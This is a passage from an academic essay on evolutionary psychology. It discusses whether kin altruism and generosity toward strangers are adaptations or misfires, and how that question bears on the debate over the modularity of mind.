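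The measure of the maternal cue is also indirect, because the researchers did not observe what participants had seen as children. In most of these studies, they counted participants as having the cue if they had lived with a sibling from the sibling's birth and knew they had the same mother. In 2007 the combined score predicted altruism better than either part alone, which suggests that it reflects more than a belief about who someone's mother is. But the score could also reflect years of being told to look after the younger sibling.

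Together, the studies make it likely that growing up with someone increases altruism toward them, even when the two are unrelated. They are weaker evidence that this happens through an estimate of kinship. If it does, an adult's devotion to a stepbrother is a misfire of kin altruism. But if it happens through friendship and exchanged favours, the stepbrother may be within the proper domain of a different motive.

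### Brothers and sisters in name

Many people also use kin terms for people they did not grow up with. Soldiers call each other brothers, nuns are sisters, priests are fathers, and citizens die for a motherland. In *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, Qirko (2021) notes that military, religious and terrorist organisations with very different beliefs all seem to use kinship cues to strengthen recruits' commitment. These cues include kin terms and uniforms that make members look alike. If these cues trigger the mechanism for helping relatives, they are part of its cultural domain, as a portrait is part of the cultural domain of face recognition.

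The kinship model gives some reason to doubt that calling soldiers "brothers" triggers kin altruism. In the model, people recognize siblings by cues such as seeing their mother nurse them and growing up with them. A recruit who joins an army at 18 has neither cue for the rest of his platoon. He has only the word "brother", and Sznycer and colleagues argue that words are poor evidence of kinship. English speakers, for example, call both their mother's sister and their uncle's wife "aunt", though only the sister is a blood relative.

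A person who uses a kinship term may also have different interests from the listener. Suppose a woman has two sons by one man and a daughter by another. She is equally related to all three and benefits if they treat each other equally. But each son has a relatedness of 1/2 to his brother and only 1/4 to his half-sister. A son who believed everything his mother said about whom to help would sometimes reduce his own inclusive fitness by helping. A sergeant's interests differ from a recruit's much more than a mother's differ from her son's, so we would expect selection to have made people wary of such appeals.

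Kin terms can still change behaviour by indicating what people owe one another. Anthropologists call it fictive kinship when people treat someone as kin while knowing that the person isn't. Godparents, for example, take on financial duties in many societies. Qirko describes how C. W. M. Hart, an anthropologist living with the Tiwi of Australia, made no progress until a woman who wanted tobacco called him "son" and he called her "mother". Her sons then called him "brother", and others worked out from this what to call him. The family knew that Hart wasn't really her son, but he had acquired a son's place and duties. When they later had to make a hard decision about what should happen to the woman, they consulted him as they would have consulted a real son.

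People also work hard to trace real but remote kinship. When Somali strangers meet, they traditionally recite their pedigrees until they reach an ancestor who matters to both. Turkmen in Central Asia know their descent for at least five to seven generations. Genetic relatedness is too low to make such distant links worth finding. Two people whose closest shared ancestors are a couple seven generations back have a relatedness of 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or 1/8,192. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favour giving up one unit of fitness for such a relative only if the relative gained more than 8,192. But knowing that a stranger belongs to an allied clan can be very useful, because the clan will expect the stranger to behave well and may punish bad behaviour.

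Qirko therefore treats this as calculation rather than a response to kinship cues. Gyuris and colleagues summarise a cross-cultural comparison which similarly found that kin terms fit genetic relatedness only loosely and better reflected how much people depend on one another. An appeal to "brothers" might increase donations or courage in battle for the same reason, without changing anyone's kinship index.

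People do not always cooperate more with those who look like kin. In *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) blended 40% of each student's face into photographs of strangers. Outside judges thought the blends looked more closely related to the students than real parents looked to their children. The students then played a game in which they could invest money with the people in the pictures. They did not invest more with people whose faces resembled their own, like them more, or expect them to cheat less. Other experiments have found that resemblance increases trust, so the question remains open. Even a strong resemblance is evidently not a dependable way to make strangers cooperate, which makes it harder to believe that a uniform works by making soldiers look like relatives.

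### Identity fusion

Some people feel so close to a group that they say they would die for it. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues call this feeling of oneness identity fusion. In one of their tests, people choose how far a small circle representing themselves overlaps with a large circle representing the group. Those who place the small circle completely inside the large one count as fused and are more willing than others to endorse fighting and dying for the group.

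The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, working with Swann and others, surveyed 179 Libyans who had joined the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Fighters on the front line felt as strongly bonded to their battalion as to their own family. Whitehouse thinks going through something terrible together can create such bonds, because people come to see the experience as part of who they are and recognise it in others who went through it.

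Fusion with a country seems to be weaker than fusion with a small group. When Swann and colleagues asked people in many countries which group they would be most inclined to die for, most chose a small group such as their family. In later experiments, the researchers prompted people fused with their country to think about the biology or values they shared with their compatriots. Both prompts made them more willing to make extreme sacrifices for their country, and in some of the experiments this was partly because they saw their compatriots as more like family.

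These experiments are better evidence than a soldier's use of the word "brother", because they link a change in how people see their group to a change in what they say they would do for it. But people can feel that a group is like a family without their minds having estimated that its members are relatives. Lieberman and colleagues didn't test shared values as a cue. Their model allows for additional cues, such as physical resemblance, and perhaps shared values or shared suffering could also raise the kinship index, but that would need separate evidence.

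The kinship index is also supposed to control sexual aversion, so if fighting side by side or calling each other brother and sister raises the index, it should increase aversion as well as loyalty. Kin terms alone don't seem to do this. Members of many churches call each other brother and sister, and plenty of them meet their spouses there. Sexual aversion may depend on childhood cues while generosity still responds to new ones, but then a single index could not control both. Researchers could measure how willing men and women in military training are to help each other, and how attracted they are to each other, at the beginning and the end. Greater willingness to help with no loss of attraction would point to friendship, duty or shared hardship rather than kin detection.

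## Is generosity to strangers a misfire or an adaptation?

People are also generous to strangers who show no cues of kinship. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, give the example of tipping in a restaurant abroad. Many travellers leave a tip even though the law doesn't require one, the waiter is not a relative, they will never come back, and nobody at home will hear about it.

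Economists study such generosity with games played for real money, in which players don't know who their partners are and meet each partner only once. In a dictator game, one player receives, say, £10 and decides how much to give to another. In an ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the first game and accept any offer in the second. But Price (2008), in *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation*, notes that players typically offer 40% to 50% in ultimatum games. When anthropologists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, Indonesia.

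Another game tests whether people repay kindness. Suppose two players each get $5 if both cooperate and $2 if neither does, while someone who defects on a cooperator gets $7 and leaves the other with nothing. If the second player sees the first cooperate before choosing, cooperating in return costs the second player $2 and can bring no later reward. Fehr and Henrich (2003) report in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* that in versions that allow degrees of cooperation, 40% to 60% of second movers give more the more they have received. Often a similar share give nothing, whatever the first player does.

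Fehr and Henrich use the term "strong reciprocity" for a willingness to sacrifice resources to reward fairness and punish unfairness, even in anonymous one-time encounters. In reciprocal altruism, by contrast, people help because they can expect something back. Refusing a low offer in an ultimatum game is an example of strong reciprocity, since the responder gives up money to punish the proposer. A gift in a dictator game is not strictly reciprocity, because the recipient has done nothing to earn it.

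### The big mistake hypothesis

According to the big mistake hypothesis, the motives behind generosity to strangers evolved in small groups, where people dealt mainly with relatives and long-term partners. Being fair was worthwhile because partners could return a favour or hold a grudge, and neighbours talked about how people treated each other. The proper domain of these motives is people who can repay what one does or tell others about it. Strangers one will never meet again are only in the actual domain.

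Price defends this view by pointing out that evolved mechanisms carry out routines and don't work out what would be best in a new situation. A toad, for example, will eat metal pellets that an experimenter rolls past it until it is stuffed with them. Price also doubts that our ancestors ever had encounters like those in the games. A hunter looking for gazelle far from home might meet an unfamiliar man. To be sure of getting away with cheating him, the hunter would have to know that the man didn't recognise him, would never see him again and couldn't describe him to anyone who might, and about the only way to be certain of that was to kill the man.

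Laboratories also look nothing like a place where nobody is watching, because they contain other players and researchers who are studying what each player does. Players may believe the promise of anonymity while their social motives still respond to the people around them.

### Generosity under uncertainty

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) start from the fact that people can't be certain they won't meet someone again. Cooperating with someone who never returns wastes one favour, but cheating someone who does return may forfeit years of useful exchange. A mind that evolved under these conditions should make the first error often to avoid making the second, just as a smoke detector is set to give many false alarms rather than miss a fire.

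They tested this idea by simulating populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation the program paired the agents at random. Some pairs interacted for a single round, and others for an average of between 2 and 100 rounds, depending on the simulation. In each round an agent could give up 1 unit to provide its partner with a benefit, which the researchers set at between 1.5 and 10 units. Cooperators played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Defectors defected in every round. Agents with higher payoffs tended to have more offspring, which inherited their dispositions with occasional mutations.

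The agents did not know whether they were in a one-time pair or a repeated one. Each saw only a number, which tended to be higher in repeated pairs and represented all the cues a person might use, such as a familiar accent or being far from home. In half of the simulations, agents used this number and the true share of one-time pairs to judge, as accurately as possible, which kind of pair was more likely. Only how they acted on this judgement could evolve. In the first generation, agents that judged their pair to be one-time almost never cooperated.

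In one set of simulation runs, half of the pairs were one-time, the benefit was 3 units, and agents that judged their pair to be one-time were wrong 16% of the time. Agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the pairs they judged to be one-time when repeated pairs lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% when they lasted ten. With clearer cues, these judgments were wrong only 7% of the time, but agents still cooperated in 47% of such pairs when repeated pairs lasted ten rounds on average.

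Cooperating can be the better choice even when the agent will probably never see its partner again. Suppose that repeated pairs last ten rounds and the partner plays tit for tat. Two cooperators each gain 3 − 1 = 2 units a round, or 20 in total, while a defector gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defecting in a repeated pair therefore forgoes 17 units, and cooperating in a one-time pair loses 1. If the chance of a repeated pair is 16%, cooperating gains an average of 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1 = 1.88 units more than defecting.

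In the other half of the simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a pair was one-time could evolve. They became very hard to convince and, with the same modest benefits, ended up cooperating in about 60% of one-time pairs and defecting in only 1% of repeated ones. The results were similar when the researchers made agents defect by accident 5% of the time and made cooperators unforgiving. Generosity in one-time pairs failed to evolve mainly where cooperation was hardly worthwhile in repeated pairs either.

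If Delton and colleagues are right, generosity to strangers is both an adaptation and a source of misfires. Each favour to someone who never returns is a false positive, but any more selfish disposition would do worse overall. Unlike the big mistake hypothesis, this account doesn't depend on one-time encounters being new, since the simulated agents had them in every generation.

### Can a bad start be repaired?

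McNally and Tanner objected that the simulated agents were too inflexible. Defectors could never start cooperating, and tit for tat answered every defection with another. A more hesitant agent could defect at first and cooperate if it met the same partner again, so it would lose much less by starting selfishly. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues agreed that such strategies might weaken selection for generosity, but said they would not reverse it. They added that hesitant agents can't explain why real people are generous at a first meeting.

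Whether the direction changes depends on how easily partners make up. Suppose, in the ten-round example, that an agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second while its partner retaliates, and that both cooperate from then on. The agent gets 3 − 1 + 16 = 18 units, only 2 fewer than if it had cooperated throughout. Cooperating first now saves 2 units in the 16% of cases where the pair interacts repeatedly but loses 1 unit in the other 84%, so defecting first is better.

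In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) ran simulations that kept the uncertainty but let agents repent and forgive. According to Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, this greatly reduced the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-time encounters, and in some cases selection favoured defection instead. Delton and Krasnow (2014) nevertheless described Zefferman's work as an independent replication of their own. They imagine a tired traveller who refuses to share a cab with a stranger at the airport, then goes to a job interview the next day and finds that the stranger is the head of the department. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) sided with the critics in the title of a later paper, *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*.

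In the cab story, the traveller lost little by being selfish if an apology at the interview would put things right. The dispute therefore depends on how forgiving people are, which more simulations can't settle. Raihani and Bshary recommend experiments to test whether people forgive a partner who defects at first and then cooperates.

### Cultural group selection

A third view is that selection favoured generosity because it helped groups to survive. Biologists have long doubted that genetic selection between groups could do this, because people who marry into other groups take their genes with them, so groups become genetically alike. But newcomers often adopt local customs, so neighbouring groups can keep different customs despite a lot of migration. If groups whose customs promote cooperation win more wars and survive more famines, those customs will spread, a process called cultural group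 selection.

Genetic evolution may then follow cultural evolution. In a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, a slight tendency to copy the majority is enough to stabilise a custom of cooperating and punishing defectors. Where people punish defectors, those inclined to cooperate avoid punishment, so ordinary selection within the group favours a cooperative psychology. Punishing puts the punisher at a disadvantage, but Boyd and colleagues found in another simulation that this disadvantage becomes very small once nearly everyone cooperates, because there is hardly anyone to punish.

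Herbert Gintis's model concerns groups threatened with extinction, for example by famine or war. Reciprocal altruism is least reliable at such times, because members may not be together later to return favours. Groups with many strong reciprocators are more likely to survive, although selfish members do better within each group. The two types therefore coexist, which fits the finding that many players reciprocate and many others never do. Fehr and Henrich see this variety as a problem for the big mistake hypothesis, because it implies that everyone should have inherited the same misfiring psychology. But people also differ in how strongly they respond to babies, so variety alone doesn't rule out a misfire.

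On this view, the proper domain of generosity includes fellow members of one's group, even strangers one won't meet again. It doesn't include foreigners, so a tip for a foreign waiter would still be a misfire. Raihani and Bshary raise a similar problem about the games. Players know nothing about their partners, so it is unclear why they should treat them as members of their own group.

Raihani and Bshary also question the evidence that groups differ enough in their customs. Later fieldwork found that cooperation varied about as much between communities within a culture as it had between cultures in earlier studies, and that local ecology and population could explain much of this variation. People don't copy the majority blindly, and in some models a tendency to conform makes helping less likely to evolve. Price adds that explanations based on advantages to individuals should come first, because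 selection among individuals is usually stronger.

Competition between groups affects how people behave today. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that such competition greatly increased contributions to a common fund, even though the groups changed every round. But the competition made contributing more profitable, so the experiment shows how people respond to incentives, not how their motives evolved.

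### How often did our ancestors meet strangers?

Fehr and Henrich use records of recent foragers to argue that encounters with strangers were common and often dangerous. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, husbands and wives were born 70 kilometres apart on average. Fehr and Henrich estimate that someone looking for a spouse ranged over an area with about 1,500 inhabitants, too many to know well. Each adult also had around 24 exchange partners, some of them very far away, and stayed with them when food or water ran short. In the drought of 1952, seven groups gathered at one water hole that many of them had never used in living memory.

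Other foragers had customs for dealing with strangers. Aboriginal Australians had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp, and usually killed those who didn't perform them. At the southern tip of South America, foragers killed several of Magellan's sailors who approached a camp without the proper ritual. Such customs would be hard to explain if strangers had been as rare as the big mistake hypothesis suggests.

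This evidence is stronger for the claim that people met strangers than for the claim that they could safely cheat them. A !Kung visitor might not know everyone in an exchange partner's camp, but the partner would hear how the visitor had behaved. The figure of 1,500 is an estimate of how many people someone could meet, not how many they traded or shared food with. Raids and chance meetings in the desert are more like the games, though many called for fighting or fleeing.

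Fehr and Henrich reply that an encounter need not be strictly one-time for cheating to pay. Let m be what each partner gets per round if both cooperate, d what each gets if both defect, and t the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. The chance of another round is p, and a cheated partner never cooperates again. Lasting cooperation is worth m/(1 − p) in total. Cheating now is worth m + t, plus p × d/(1 − p) from later rounds of mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if

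p > t / (m − d + t)

With the dollar payoffs above, m is 5, d is 2 and t is 2, so the chance of another round must exceed 2/5, or 40%. If hunger raised the gain from cheating to 27, the chance would have to exceed 27/30, or 90%. Our ancestors must have faced situations on both sides of the threshold, so selection should have favoured those who could tell them apart. Someone who knows to defect when the chance of meeting again is 30% should also defect when it is zero.

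That is a serious objection to the big mistake hypothesis, but a weaker one to Delton and colleagues' account, in which agents can tell the two situations apart, though imperfectly. Meeting someone once is some evidence that you will meet them again. *We'll Meet Again*, an analysis of people's records of their social contacts, predicts some chance of future contact even with someone a person has met only once in the past 30 days. But the records are modern, and experimenters tell players they won't meet again, which is much better evidence of a one-time encounter than any forager had.

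### Can people tell one-time from repeated play?

Players take account of what the experimenter tells them. When they could punish each other in a game about contributing to a common fund, they contributed 95% of their money if they stayed with the same group, and 60% to 70% if they met each group only once. In a series of ultimatum games, 82% of responders held out for larger offers when future partners could see what they had accepted. Players also adjust at once to other changes. Fehr and Henrich report that responders rejected an offer of 20% with a probability of 0.8 when they were alone, but only 0.15 when there were five responders and refusing was unlikely to punish the proposer. They doubt that people who adjust this quickly would overlook that a game is played only once.

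Price answers that a mechanism can respond to repetition and still be too generous. Players give less in one-time games than in repeated ones, so they can tell the difference, but they still give more than someone interested only in money would. The simulated agents did the same. These experiments rule out a mechanism that ignores repetition, but not one that responds to it and is still too generous. Knowing that a partner won't return may not stop people from being generous, just as knowing that a puppy is a dog doesn't stop them from feeling tenderness toward it.

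Perhaps players don't believe the experimenter. But when Fehr and Henrich asked 120 people after a series of one-time games, 96% said they had assumed that their partners were new each time and that their identity would remain secret. Delton and colleagues reply that the beliefs people report may not be the ones that guide their behaviour. Fehr and Henrich object that appeals to unconscious belief are almost impossible to refute.

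The objection has some force, but experimenters can test it by varying the evidence of privacy. Delton and colleagues cite research in which verbal assurances of anonymity often failed to make players less generous, but players did become less generous when they could see for themselves that nobody could identify them. They also cite an experiment in which pictures of eyes made people more generous. Raihani and Bshary point out that they and other researchers failed to replicate the effect of eyes, so visible anonymity is the better evidence.

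### Why don't captive primates do the same?

Many monkeys and apes live in small groups and meet the same individuals every day, as early humans presumably did. Zoos and laboratories often keep them in much larger groups than they would form in the wild. Fehr and Henrich argue that if life in small groups leaves a species with generosity that misfires in large ones, captive primates should show it. Captive primates don't show this generosity, and wild chimpanzees don't treat strangers as partners either. Their patrols often attack or kill outnumbered members of other groups.

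However, a motive can misfire only in a species that has it, and Fehr and Henrich themselves say that unrelated primates cooperate far less than unrelated humans do. Animals in a large captive group also see each other daily rather than meeting only once, so they may be in unusual company without facing anything like an anonymous game.

They also ask, more tellingly, why repeated dealings made humans so much more cooperative than other primates. Delton and colleagues suggest that human life offered unusually many long relationships and valuable exchanges, the conditions under which their simulated agents became generous. Defenders of cultural group selection would point to culture, which humans depend on far more than other primates do. The behaviour of captive primates is consistent with both explanations.

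### Combining reciprocity and group competition

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue that neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups is enough on its own for cooperation to evolve. They simulated populations of 40 groups of 24 individuals. Each individual could give a partner any share of what it had, rather than only cooperate or defect, and the partner received twice the amount given. A strategy specified how much to give at first and how to respond to each amount received.

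When pairs within groups interacted 100 times and groups didn't compete, generous strategies spread but didn't last. Most individuals came to start generously and to give back more than they received. Since everyone was already giving a lot, how they would have responded to smaller gifts hardly mattered, and those responses drifted at random. This allowed ambiguous strategies to emerge, which return more than a small gift but less than a large one, such as 4 for a gift of 2 and 7 for a gift of 10. Individuals who always gave back less than they received then replaced the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation survived only when the researchers ruled out ambiguous strategies in advance. Delton and colleagues' agents couldn't use ambiguous strategies either, so their result may depend on the same restriction.

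On its own, competition between groups did little better. It produced generosity within groups only if few individuals migrated, they migrated before cooperating (so they didn't take the gains to another group), and the richer group nearly always won. But when groups competed and their members also interacted repeatedly, generosity within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions, because competition favoured the groups in which cooperation had not yet collapsed.

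The researchers compared these results with the behaviour of two peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who live about 30 kilometres apart and remember no hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half of a good day's wage, and could give some of it to a partner, anonymously and only once. First movers gave more to members of their own group. Second movers tended to give back more than they received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was from the other. Only the simulations that combined repeated dealings with group competition reliably produced this pattern.

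The match is impressive, but people could also learn from experience that their own group is more trustworthy. The players weren't entirely selfish toward outsiders, since they returned more to those who gave more. In the simulations, some reciprocity toward outsiders persisted because dealings with them had little effect on reproduction, so selection against it was weak. Generosity toward foreigners may be a by-product that was never harmful enough for selection to remove. Batson suggested something similar about sympathy for animals.

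### Strangers as future partners

Raihani and Bshary think the games leave out several ways that helping strangers could benefit the helper. People outside laboratories can usually choose their partners. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* lists partner choice, along with repetition and population structure, as one of three broad explanations of cooperation. Carrying a stranger's bag is an easy way to find out whether the stranger is friendly, and it may make onlookers want the helper as a partner. People rarely hand strangers $100 bills, which is consistent with their using small favours to test strangers.

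Some help is also worth giving even if the other person does nothing. If a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers, each would like the other to clear it, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Real exchanges also often happen in stages. Two strangers who trade a little at a time can each stop as soon as the other cheats, so they can cooperate safely even if they never meet again.

If ancestral encounters were like these, many strangers were in the proper domain of generosity because they were possible partners. An anonymous player in a dictator game would still be outside it, since that player can't become a partner, help with a shared problem or take turns.

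### What would separate the explanations?

The big mistake hypothesis would gain support if generosity disappeared in a setting with cues of privacy that people's social motives respond to. Price suggests that such a setting would be a remote place without witnesses rather than a room full of researchers. Delton and colleagues' account implies that some generosity should remain even there, and that people should give more when a lasting partnership would be more valuable, even if they believe they won't meet the other person again. The account also works only if first impressions are hard to repair.

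Cultural group selection implies that people should favour members of their own group even when they don't expect to meet them again. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* varied both the partner's group and the number of interactions participants expected. Participants shared an average of 5.36 units in the first of several interactions with the same partner and 4.04 in a single interaction. They also shared more with their own group (5.16) than with outsiders (4.25), and this preference did not differ reliably with the number of interactions they expected. That fits cultural group selection, but belonging to the same group may also have been a cue, in ancestral environments, that two people would meet again. People might still respond to that cue when an experimenter tells them they will interact only once.

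Long-distance traders would make a better test if they deal with the same foreigners for years but meet many of their compatriots only once. When they meet someone new, they should be more generous to a foreigner if the motive depends on the chance of meeting again, and more generous to a compatriot if it evolved through competition between groups.

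## Does the distinction require a modular mind?

Sperber introduced proper and actual domains as part of a theory that the mind is entirely modular, which many psychologists and philosophers reject. They could still accept the distinction, because a misfire requires only a mechanism that selection favoured for responding to certain things and that relies on cues to find them. Modularity matters more for other questions, such as whether knowing that a cue is misleading can stop a misfire, and whether parental care, kin altruism and reciprocity are one motive or several.

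### Strict and loose modules

The modern debate began when Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) revived the view that explaining mental life takes many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that Fodor thought typical of modules, including that they work fast and automatically, deal with a narrow range of things, and break down in characteristic ways. The most important feature is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated module can use only its inputs and its own store of information, not everything the person knows. This is why two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

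Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense, but that thinking was not. Anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe. A fact about archaeology, for example, may bear on a question in astronomy, and an encapsulated system couldn't use such evidence.

By this standard, sympathy is not a module. Batson's students felt sorry for Kayla after reading about her, so their sympathy drew on language and what they knew about broken legs. But some motives do persist despite particular pieces of knowledge. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, discuss an experiment in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Fehr and Henrich had objected that people would eat it for a small amount of money. Barrett and Kurzban reply that if knowing it was fudge had removed the disgust, people would not have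 needed to be paid to eat it.

The reply is convincing for this piece of knowledge, but beliefs can also cause disgust. Someone who hears that an ordinary brownie contains faeces will feel sick at the thought of eating it. Barrett and Kurzban accept that mechanisms are encapsulated from only some kinds of information. For them, a module is a functionally specialised mechanism, one that evolved to do a particular job. It may use information from all over the mind, much as a search engine is specialised but can search the whole internet.

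The philosopher Peter Carruthers also dropped Fodor's strict encapsulation. In his account, a module can use some outside information, but not all of it. He mainly kept the ideas that damage to a module can leave other systems largely intact and that the rest of the mind can't access its inner workings.

Sperber adds that a module must be distinguishable in the brain and have its own history of development. In his view, modules compete for the brain's limited energy, so a module does not always respond to a suitable input. For example, he would recognise his Paris dentist at once if they met face to face, but might not recognise him among thirty people at a lecture in London until near the end. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people watching a basketball being passed around failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players.

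A motive's actual domain includes all the things that meet its input conditions, even when they don't trigger a response. A commuter running for a train may feel nothing for a puppy that would have charmed them at a quieter time, but the puppy still meets the input conditions of parental care and so belongs to that motive's actual domain.

### The argument for massive modularity

According to the massive modularity hypothesis, modules make up the whole mind, including the parts that reason and make decisions. Cosmides and Tooby give the main argument for it. Our ancestors repeatedly faced problems such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than a general one, so selection should have produced many of them. Barrett and Kurzban add that a general mechanism would have to search through endless possible conclusions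 from what it observes, whereas a specialised one can have information about its problem built in.

Critics doubt that specialised mechanisms are always better than general ones. A few general problem-solvers with access to specialised information might do as well. For instance, a person could have one system for making decisions and separate stores of knowledge about babies, debts and snakes.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, also points out that massive modularity doesn't follow from the theory of natural selection. A simple version of the Price equation describes how selection changes the average value of a trait:

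Δz = Cov(w, z) / W

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as willingness to help, w is the individual's fitness, and W is the population's average fitness. If more helpful individuals tend to have more offspring, Cov(w, z) is positive and average helpfulness rises by Δz. Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation with a few further assumptions, but massive modularity does not, because the equation relates traits to fitness and doesn't specify how a brain produces them. Selection can therefore favour kin altruism whether the mind has one mechanism or many.

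### The input problem

Fodor's best-known objection to massive modularity is the input problem. Suppose the mind has one module for triangles and another for squares. Whatever sends each shape to the right module must take in both triangles and squares, so it is less specialised than either module. If it is one of several modules, something with a still wider domain must sort the inputs for all of them. The regress seems to end only with a general mechanism, in which case the mind isn't modular throughout.

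Barrett answers that modules could select their own inputs, as enzymes do. Many kinds of enzyme share the same pool of molecules in a cell, and each binds to the molecules that fit it, so nothing has to direct the molecules to the right enzyme. Similarly, eyes and ears are both exposed to light and sound, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound. The sight of a crying child could likewise be available to many mechanisms, and parental care would respond because the sight meets its input conditions.

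Sperber has a similar picture, in which modules receive the outputs of other modules and process those that meet their input conditions. *In Defense of Massive Modularity* suggests that when several modules have suitable inputs, competition for resources could settle which should run, without a central decision-maker. For example, someone who wakes up and sees a wet street normally infers that it has rained. But if they remember that today is the first of the month, when cleaners wash the street, this may be salient enough to stop the inference. Sperber admits that the idea is too vague to impress a grant-awarding body, but it does show that Fodor hadn't ruled out every alternative to a general mechanism.

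Barrett's answer implies that misfires will happen, because if modules select their own inputs by detectable features, they will also accept other things with those features. Fodor's alternative implies the same, because a general sorter would also have to recognise babies by cues, and would sometimes send puppies to the mechanism for parental care. We therefore can't decide between the two views by showing that misfires exist.

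### Learned attachments

A mechanism can have a proper domain even if experience determines what triggers it. In filial imprinting, a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object soon after hatching and follows it. The object is normally the mother, but it can be a box or a ball if that is what the chick sees.

Chicks also have an early bias. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and colleagues found that chicks reared in the dark could develop a preference for a stuffed hen without having seen one. The arrangement of the head and neck seemed to attract them, and stuffed animals of other species attracted them about as much. Damage to part of the forebrain greatly weakened the preferences of chicks trained on a red box, but had much less effect on those trained on a stuffed hen. The early bias and the learned attachment therefore seem to depend partly on different mechanisms.

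The proper domain of the chick's attachment is always its mother, but the actual domain narrows. At first many objects could trigger the attachment, and later only the familiar object and things like it do. If a chick has imprinted on a box, the box is a false positive, and the mother the chick now ignores is a false negative.

Mechanisms that learn can go wrong in two ways. A chick can attach to the wrong object, or it can attach to its mother and later follow another hen that looks like her. Human kin altruism may work similarly. People may learn to treat an unrelated stepbrother they grew up with as a brother, or they may mistake a stranger in a crowd for their actual brother.

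A response shaped by learning can persist even when a person knows it is mistaken. Susceptibility to the illusion that two equal lines differ in length varies between cultures, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. Upbringing seems to influence whether people see the illusion, but those who do still see it after measuring the lines.

It can be unclear whether learning adds information to an existing mechanism or creates a new one. Rats learn to avoid any food that seems to have made them sick. Sperber says this could be the work of a single mechanism with a growing list of foods, or of one that produces a new, smaller mechanism for each food. One way to find out would be to test whether brain damage can remove one aversion and leave the others. But if a rat eats wholesome food and then falls ill from an infection, its aversion to the food is a misfire on either account.

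Even if motives come from general learning, with no special mechanism for each, selection must still have made some things rewarding. People learn to like particular foods partly because they taste sweet, and sweetness usually meant energy in the foods our ancestors ate. Saccharin is sweet but provides no energy, so it is in the actual domain of the taste for sweetness but outside the proper one. A learned liking for one brand of diet cola has no proper domain of its own, because selection didn't produce it, but it depends on the taste for sweetness, which does have one. Similarly, if children learned to look after babies only because babies smiled at them, we would still have to ask why selection made smiles rewarding.

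### Learning modules and cultural gadgets

Reading is a specialised ability that people learn, and it is too recent to be an adaptation. It consistently uses the same area on the left side of the brain. Sperber cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's suggestion that this area already had a similar role in recognising objects and adjusts to letters as children learn to read.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that much more of the human mind is like reading. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children acquire abilities such as imitation and understanding other people's thoughts from their culture, through mostly general learning processes. She calls these abilities "gadgets". In her view, genes contribute simpler things, such as a friendly temperament and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Sperber, by contrast, thinks that most learning depends on innate mechanisms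 specialised for particular subjects, such as language.

A gadget can still have a proper domain if cultural selection gave it a function. Egeland notes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that cultural evolution can also produce complex adaptations. Printed words are then in the proper domain of reading, although genetic selection never favoured reading. If fairness toward strangers is a gadget that spread because it helped people trade, unfamiliar customers are in its proper domain. Tenderness toward infants is less likely to be a gadget, because other mammals care for their young without human culture.

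Kim Sterelny, who with Griffiths raised the grain problem, has a different objection to massive modularity. Innate modules suit problems that stay the same, but people keep changing their own surroundings, and other people hide or fake the cues that modules would rely on. If everyone trusted the same few signs of honesty, cheats would soon learn to fake them. Sterelny thinks people cope largely by learning in settings that earlier generations have organised, as when a child practises a craft beside a skilled adult.

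Viciana and Dumitru reply to critics such as Sterelny that a module can respond to a narrow range of inputs and still be useful in many environments. For example, a mechanism for copying the most successful people could help someone learn to hunt seals in the Arctic or grow yams in the tropics. This reply answers the objection about changing environments better than the one about faked cues, since people can also fake success. If Sterelny is right, what triggers trust should vary more between societies than what triggers tenderness toward babies.

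### What the distinction needs

David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that much of the debate is a misunderstanding. Fodor's modules are parts of the mind closed off from a central self with access to everything the person knows. Evolutionary psychologists describe the mind purely as mechanisms with inputs and outputs, none of which has access to everything. Fodor's followers therefore took massive modularity to mean a mind made of isolated reflexes, while evolutionary psychologists meant only that the mind has many specialised parts. Pietraszewski and Wertz advise evolutionary psychologists to stop talking about modularity and refer to functional mechanisms or systems instead.

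Egeland replies that people on both sides often use "modularity" to mean domain specificity, the idea that a mechanism handles only a narrow range of information. They really do disagree about how common such mechanisms are, and only evidence can settle the question.

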